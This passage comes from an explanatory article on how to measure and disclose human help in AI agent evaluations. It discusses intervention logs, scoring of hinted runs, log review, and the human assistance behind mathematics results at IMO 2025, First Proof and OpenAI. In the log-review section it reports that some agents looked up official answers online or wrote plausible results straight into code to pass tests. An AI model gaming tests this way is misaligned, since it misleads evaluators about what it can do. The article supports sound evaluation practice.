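The log records what the operator sent, but not why. It may not identify the operator either, because the server that relays the messages has no login system of its own. UK AISI warns that anyone who can reach the server's network port can control the agent. The group would still have to write down what prompted the help, who gave it and how they classified it.

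UK AISI says that Inspect records every intervention, but the guide describes logging only for actions that go through Inspect. If an operator logs in to the virtual machine directly and corrects a file, nothing in the guide suggests that Inspect would record the change. If the agent later opens the file, the log will contain the new text, but a reader would have no way to tell that a person had written it.

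Evaluators can close this gap with a logged console, as in the sample protocol. They can also save the files at regular intervals and look for changes that the agent's actions don't explain.

### Scoring runs that got hints

Evaluators can use a good record to work out what an agent achieved before it got a hint. Suppose the group runs the library task ten times with one agent. A run passes if the agent completes the table correctly within 48 hours. All the numbers are invented.

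| Run | First hint | Table correct at first hint, or at the end if there was none | Result | Interventions of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 100% | Pass at 20 h | 0 |
| 2 | None | 100% | Pass at 30 h | 2 |
| 3 | None | 100% | Pass at 40 h | 9 |
| 4 | None | 60% | Fail at 48 h | 1 |
| 5 | None | 40% | Fail at 48 h | 0 |
| 6 | 10 h | 10% | Pass at 35 h | 1 |
| 7 | 16 h | 20% | Pass at 38 h | 2 |
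| 8 | 24 h | 50% | Pass at 44 h | 3 |
| 9 | 28 h | 30% | Fail at 48 h | 6 |
| 10 | 36 h | 80% | Pass at 46 h | 1 |

The agent passed seven of the ten runs, but only three without a hint. A run counts as "helped" only if the agent received a task-specific hint, so restarting a browser does not count. Runs spoiled by a fault need the separate treatment described earlier.

One option is to score progress up to the first hint, which gives an average of 59% (third column). This gives the agent credit for partial work, but no credit for anything more it might have achieved alone after that point. Run 6 counts as 10% even though the agent had 38 hours left. The score is therefore cautious, and calculating it requires a copy of the table saved at the time of each hint.

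Another option is to report separate success rates. The agent passed three of five runs without hints (60%) and four of five with them (80%). The operators chose which runs to help, so the difference of 20 percentage points doesn't measure the effect of the hints. The 60% is also a poor estimate of how the agent would do alone, because it leaves out the five runs in which an operator thought the agent needed a hint, which were probably going worse than the rest.

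If we assume that a hint never turns a pass into a failure, we can set limits on the agent's pass rate without hints. It would have passed runs 1 to 3 and failed runs 4, 5 and 9. It could have passed or failed the other four, so its pass rate would have been between 30% and 70%.

A more elaborate method comes from medical statistics. When researchers lose track of a patient before a study ends, they use the data collected up to that point and treat the later outcome as unknown. Evaluators can do the same with an agent's run, using only the data from before the first hint. Run 6 then shows only that the agent had not passed after ten hours.

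To estimate the unaided success rate, we look at each unaided pass in turn and count the runs that were still going without a hint:

- At 20 hours there were eight such runs and one passed, so 7/8 of them had still not passed.
- At 30 hours there were five and one passed, which leaves 4/5.
- At 40 hours there were three and one passed, which leaves 2/3.

The estimated chance of not passing within 48 hours is 7/8 × 4/5 × 2/3, or 47%, so the estimated chance of passing is 53%. Statisticians call this calculation the Kaplan–Meier method.

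The method assumes that runs that got a hint had the same prospects as runs still going without one. That would be true if the operators had timed the hints at random. When they help agents that look stuck, the assumption fails and 53% is probably too high.

The same ten runs can therefore give success rates of 30%, 53%, 60% or 70%. Chance adds more uncertainty, since three passes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The group could publish the whole table and summarise it as "three of ten passed without hints, and four more passed with them". Readers could then apply whichever scoring method suits their purpose.

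The last column shows why the number of interventions alone is misleading. Runs without hints averaged 2.4 interventions, almost the same as the 2.6 for runs with hints. Run 3 had the most interventions, but all nine were browser restarts, and the agent did the research alone. Run 6 had only one, but it corrected the agent's misunderstanding of the entire task. Run 5 had none because nobody noticed that the agent kept saving wrong figures.

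### What log review can catch

An intervention record contains only what the operators considered interventions. Reading the agents' logs can reveal other help, as well as faults that should have been repaired but weren't.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, using one shared system to launch the agents, track costs and save the logs. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. The researchers then had a language model search 1,634 logs from three of the benchmarks for broken instructions, failed tool calls, successful self-correction, checking of results, obstacles in the environment, and shortcuts.

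Their most relevant finding came from τ-Bench, a customer-service test. The benchmark's official files included an agent whose prompt contained worked examples, and when the researchers reviewed the logs, they found that some of these examples were tasks from the test. The agent had therefore started with some of the answers, but an intervention record would have been empty because no operator had intervened. The researchers discovered the overlap only after they had paid for the runs, and they discarded that agent's results.

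In eight cases on AssistantBench, a test of web research, agents also found the official answers online, either in the published dataset or in a paper. On two other benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

Agents met at least one obstacle, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. Evaluators can examine those runs, but repairs would not necessarily have rescued all of them, because an agent can meet an obstacle and fail for another reason.

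The logs also give reasons not to help too early. On two of the benchmarks, almost every run included a failed tool call, even when the agent succeeded, so a rule that triggered help after any failed call would have applied to nearly all of them. Agents were also 1.5 to 4 times more likely to succeed when they corrected a mistake by themselves, though this is only a correlation.

Log review can miss problems. Kapoor and colleagues checked by hand a sample of the logs that the language model had flagged. This can show how many flags were false alarms but not how many problems the model missed. No log review can find what is missing from the log, such as a file that somebody edited directly or nine failed attempts that the developer deleted.

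### Questions for a claim of autonomy

Most readers of a published result have neither the logs nor the time to read them. They can still ask:

- What did people give the agent before it started, including the prompt and any special tools?
- What did they tell it or change while it worked, in exact words?
- How many attempts did it make, on how many tasks, and who chose the ones to report?
- Did anyone correct, complete or combine its work before the graders saw it?
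- Who ran the test, and can outsiders read the full logs?

Mathematics is a good test case for these questions because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on who helped. That makes it easier to separate arguments about autonomy from arguments about quality.

### Hints at the 2025 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school pupils with six very hard problems. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes software that has a language model check and revise its own proofs. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the software produced solutions to five of the 2025 problems.

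In the first two versions of the paper, three of those solutions were unaided. The hint for Problem 1 was to use mathematical induction, and the hint for Problem 2 was to use analytic geometry, which means solving a geometry problem with coordinates and algebra. Both hints were general, and an experienced contestant might have thought of them without knowing the solution, but they were still task-specific because someone had picked a suitable method for each problem. The fair summary at that point was that three problems were solved without hints and two with them.

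Huang and Yang later deleted the two hints from the prompt, changed nothing else and ran the software again. Gemini still solved both problems but needed more computation, so the hints had not supplied an idea that the system was unable to find. The researchers then used two other models, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, to solve all five problems without hints. They kept the original hinted solutions in a separate appendix, so readers can compare the two sets.

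### Human help in First Proof

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own research that they have solved but whose proofs they haven't published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the first batch, from February 2026, as an informal experiment. Anyone could work on the ten problems for a week. The organisers didn't enforce rules, grade the solutions or verify whether the AI systems had worked alone.

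OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems, which it said were produced with "limited human supervision". People sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. After feedback from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style. For some problems, they picked the best of a few attempts.

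Suggesting a strategy for one problem is a task-specific hint, even if the model came up with the strategy itself, because a person judged which idea was worth pursuing. A request to clarify a step can also be a hint, since it reveals where an expert saw a weakness, though a formatting request is harmless. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was less clean than it would want in a controlled evaluation.

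Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after expert feedback, OpenAI believed at least five of its model's proofs were likely correct and withdrew its confidence in another. Those five are evidence of what the model and its human helpers could do together, but without the transcripts nobody can tell how many the model would have proved alone.

The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* calls the human prompting "rule-breaking". That is a little harsh because the organisers enforced no rules, though they did write on their website that an AI should not rely on people for any mathematical idea. The Stack also reports that OpenAI later updated its submission and believed that a simple prompting strategy could now be enough. The official solutions were public by then, so readers should also ask whether the model could have seen them.

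Google DeepMind was stricter. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) copied the problems word for word into Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Gemini. A fixed second prompt then checked each answer and turned it into a finished document. Nobody asked the agent for clarification or edited its proofs. The team emailed the solutions to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline, so they could not have been copied from the official ones.

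Aletheia's headline score was six of ten problems solved, although two of seven experts did not accept the proof of Problem 8. The team ran two versions of Aletheia and used its own expertise to choose a preferred solution for each problem. By the team's assessment, one version solved four problems and the other five, counting the disputed one. This human choice therefore raised the score by one problem over the better version's and by two over the other's.

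Feng and colleagues disclose this and warn that human selection can offer "a potentially huge performance advantage". They are right to treat it separately from help during the run, because selection can't improve a proof and each of the six is still the agent's own work. But a mathematician who can't tell a correct proof from a subtly flawed one would not get six correct answers from the same pair of agents.

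For the second batch, in May and June 2026, the First Proof organisers ran the tests themselves. Each of four systems got the ten problems on a fresh cloud machine and had up to 24 hours to return its answers, with no further interaction. The organisers restricted outside access to the machines and agreed to publish the code, logs and costs. Expert referees then graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them.

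Abouzaid and colleagues call the autonomy of these systems "near-guaranteed", which seems fair. The only human help they mention after the start was an attempt to fix minor formatting errors that stopped a document from compiling. For seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems got a passing grade. That combined figure also involves selection, because a user could match it only by running all four systems and knowing which answers to trust.

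The organisers also planned a less formal round for the public. They decided not to verify autonomy there, but asked participants for a complete transcript of their interaction with the AI and a record of the resources used.

### Interaction cards

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way to disclose human help. Its "human-AI interaction card" lists the main exchanges in order, shows whether a person or an AI system was responsible for each, and links to the raw prompts and outputs.

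One card covers a paper on eigenweights, a type of constant in arithmetic geometry. A person asked Aletheia to calculate them for one family of mathematical objects and then for two others, and it solved the problem correctly each time. On another card, Aletheia supplied an outline with the crucial ideas for a proof about graphs, and two mathematicians worked out the details and found simpler proofs for some parts, which is almost the reverse of the usual division of labour. On a third card, Aletheia solved a problem posed by Paul Erdős and Ronald Graham. People and another Gemini system then generalised the result, and people completed a rigorous proof.

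The researchers also sort results into three levels. Level H is for mainly human work, C for work to which both humans and AI made an essential contribution, and A for work that is "essentially autonomous". They put the eigenweights paper at level A and the other two at C. Level A still permits help that isn't "essential", such as correcting minor inaccuracies, so assigning it takes the same kind of judgment as telling a system fix from a hint.

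The cards are short enough that people will read them, and the links let a sceptic check the details. They would be more informative with two more lines, one for the number of attempts and one for who chose among them. A card for one successful result has no place for the failures around it, and the eigenweights and graph papers came out of a larger effort in which, for most problems, the AI made no progress on its own. The First Proof card lists the two prompts and the responses, but the choice between two agents appears only in the main text.

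The same paper gives an example of how much selection can hide. Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open. Aletheia's own checker reduced its answers to 212 candidates, and mathematicians could mark 200 of these as right or wrong. They found that 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Some of those 13 answers were already in the literature. A card for each of the 13 could truthfully describe a correct answer produced without human hints, but a reader would not learn that they came from 700 problems.

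### OpenAI's intervention figure

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It also reported that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated 4–8 hours had involved at least one intervention.

The statistic shows only that people intervened in these tasks, not that the tasks "needed" intervention, as some press coverage put it. A researcher might interrupt an agent to correct a serious error, or because they had changed their mind about what they wanted. OpenAI does say, however, that agents still require significant human steering.

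The post doesn't define an intervention, so we don't know whether restarting a program, approving a command and explaining the solution all count the same. If they do, the figure has the same weakness as the last column of the ten-run table. The post also gives no error rate for the AI classifier that sorted the tasks.

The figure also covers only successful tasks, so it isn't a success rate. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks and succeed at 60, 33 of them with an intervention and 27 without. If interventions never do harm, the agents would have succeeded at between 27 and 60 tasks with no interventions.

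None of this contradicts the announcement, because OpenAI defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks "under human direction", and interns normally get some supervision. The figure would undermine only a claim that the agents already work alone. OpenAI could make the figure much more informative by reporting repairs, approvals, changes of plan and hints separately, and by publishing the success rate on tasks in which nobody gave a hint.
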